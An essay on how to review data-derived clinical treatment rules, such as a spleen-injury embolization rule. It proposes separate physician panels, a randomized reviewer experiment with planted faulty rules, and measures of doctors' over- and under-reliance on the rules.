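A rule can show uncertainty more forcefully by listing several treatments when the estimates can't separate them. Clinicians can overlook a wide interval, but a list leaves them without a single recommendation to follow. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) applies this idea to deciding whether to give trauma patients a massive transfusion. The best of the rules, learned from 32,480 records, left the decision open for 15% of 6,679 new patients.

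However, doctors may want help most with those patients. Some physicians in the sepsis experiment complained about getting several conflicting options, and the physicians as a group did no better with these options than without advice. An open recommendation also reflects only the uncertainty that the method can measure. If an unrecorded factor has biased the estimates, the rule may recommend a single treatment that appears certain but is wrong.

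### A second panel, and better questions

Having a second panel judge the revised rule avoids counting the first panel's opinion twice, though nobody seems to have measured how much this improves the review. Developers have to find more doctors, and the second panel adds little if its members trained with the first. For the spleen rule, the second panel should include doctors from other hospitals, and radiologists who perform embolization as well as surgeons who remove spleens.

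Asking reviewers for reasons may also help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which an AI's explanations, combined with guided reflection, reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate. The reflection may have contributed to the improvement, but the paper's summary of the study doesn't separate its effect from that of the explanations.

Another proposal is to ask reviewers what would change their minds. The junior doctor who objects to the drip rule might say she would accept it if tablets also did better among patients who were equally ill on arrival, which developers can check. If she says nothing would persuade her, developers know that more data won't settle the matter. But doctors sometimes sense a problem before they can explain it, so developers should also record objections given without reasons, so that the most articulate reviewers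 don't decide everything.

### A protocol for the spleen rule

The following plan combines these remedies. Its numbers are proposals.

Twelve doctors help to revise the rule. If one doctor in five would notice a particular fault, a panel of twelve has a 93% chance of including someone who does. For a fault that one in twenty would notice, the chance is 46%. The developers then fix the wording, and 96 other trauma surgeons and interventional radiologists, none of whom works with the developers, judge it.

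The researchers randomly assign the 96 doctors to four groups of 24. They balance the groups for experience because *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that more experienced participants relied less on an AI.

| Group | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| No rule | The patient only |
| Rule at once | The patient and the rule together |
| Decide first | The patient, then the rule after she has chosen a treatment and rated her confidence |
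| Decide first, with evidence | The same, with patient counts, intervals and missing variables printed beside the rule |

The second and third groups differ only in the order, and the third and fourth only in the printed evidence.

Each doctor treats the same 24 written patient cases in random order. Beforehand, five experts, who have not seen the rule, score every treatment for every case. In eight cases, the experts agree with the rule. In another eight, there is a clear reason against the rule's recommendation, such as a torn bowel that needs open surgery anyway. The last eight come from the disputed leaf for very low blood pressure and a low shock index, where the rule recommends embolization against the guidelines. At 106 seconds per case, the median in the 2026 sepsis experiment, the 24 cases would take each doctor about 42 minutes.

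**Planted rules.** Every doctor then reads eight short rules without seeing their sources. Two are real: the spleen rule and a tree from *Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning* (2025) that uses coma score, injury grade, diabetes and smoking. The other six come from simulated records, and three of those are faulty. One relies on a blood result that arrives the next day, one fits random noise, and one is confounded.

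The invented outcomes must not contradict established medicine, or a doctor could be right to reject a rule that is sound in the simulation. Panossian and colleagues call the role of embolization in grade 3 injuries debatable, so the six simulated rules could concern those patients. At least one sound rule should recommend something unusual, because otherwise a doctor could score well by approving whatever looks familiar.

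**Measures.** The definitions of the first two results below follow *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), with the experts' scores as the standard.

| Result | What would count |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | A doctor drops a treatment the experts favour for a wrong one that the rule recommends. In the group that sees the rule at once, more doctors choose the wrong treatment than in the group without the rule. |
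| Under-reliance | A doctor first chooses a treatment the experts rate lower, and keeps it although the rule recommends the one they favour. |
| Genuine fault found | A doctor's objection names something that can be checked, and people who did not make the objection confirm it in the records or the methods. |

Each group makes 192 decisions about patients for whom there is a clear reason not to follow the rule's advice. If doctors follow the advice in about 20% of those decisions, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups extends about 8 percentage points either way, and further if each doctor's decisions tend to be alike. The researchers also report how often doctors object to the faulty planted rules and to the sound ones, because the share of faults caught is hard to interpret on its own.

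Besides the transfusion question, the spleen rule has at least one other problem that reviewers ought to find. Panossian and colleagues left out patients who died in the emergency department, but when a patient arrives, a surgeon can't know whether that patient will die there. If the doctors who see a list of the exclusions miss this problem, they will probably miss subtler ones.

**What is tested.** Only some parts of the plan have evidence behind them:

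| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Deciding first | Tested in diagnosis, with mixed results |
| Experts who score treatments beforehand | Used in a sepsis treatment experiment |
| Wrong recommendations for single patients | Tested in diagnosis and treatment |
| Hiding the source | Source labels tested on diagnostic advice; a proposal for treatment rules |
| Whole faulty rules from simulated records | Proposal |
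| Counts and missing variables beside the rule | Proposal |
| Separate panels to revise and to judge | Proposal |
| Asking what would change the reviewer's mind | Proposal |

The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that senior physicians were paid $199 for a one-hour session. At that rate, 108 doctors would cost about $21,500, not including the work of simulating records and checking objections. Recruitment may be harder. Sivaraman and colleagues drew 247 participants from lists of 1,691 physicians, so recruiting 108 at the same participation rate would require a list of about 740.

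For the eight disputed patients, the researchers record only which treatment the doctors choose and whether the rule changes their choice. If half of the surgeons switch from surgery to embolization, they may have deferred to a faulty rule or learned from a good one. Finding out which would require a trial of the two treatments.
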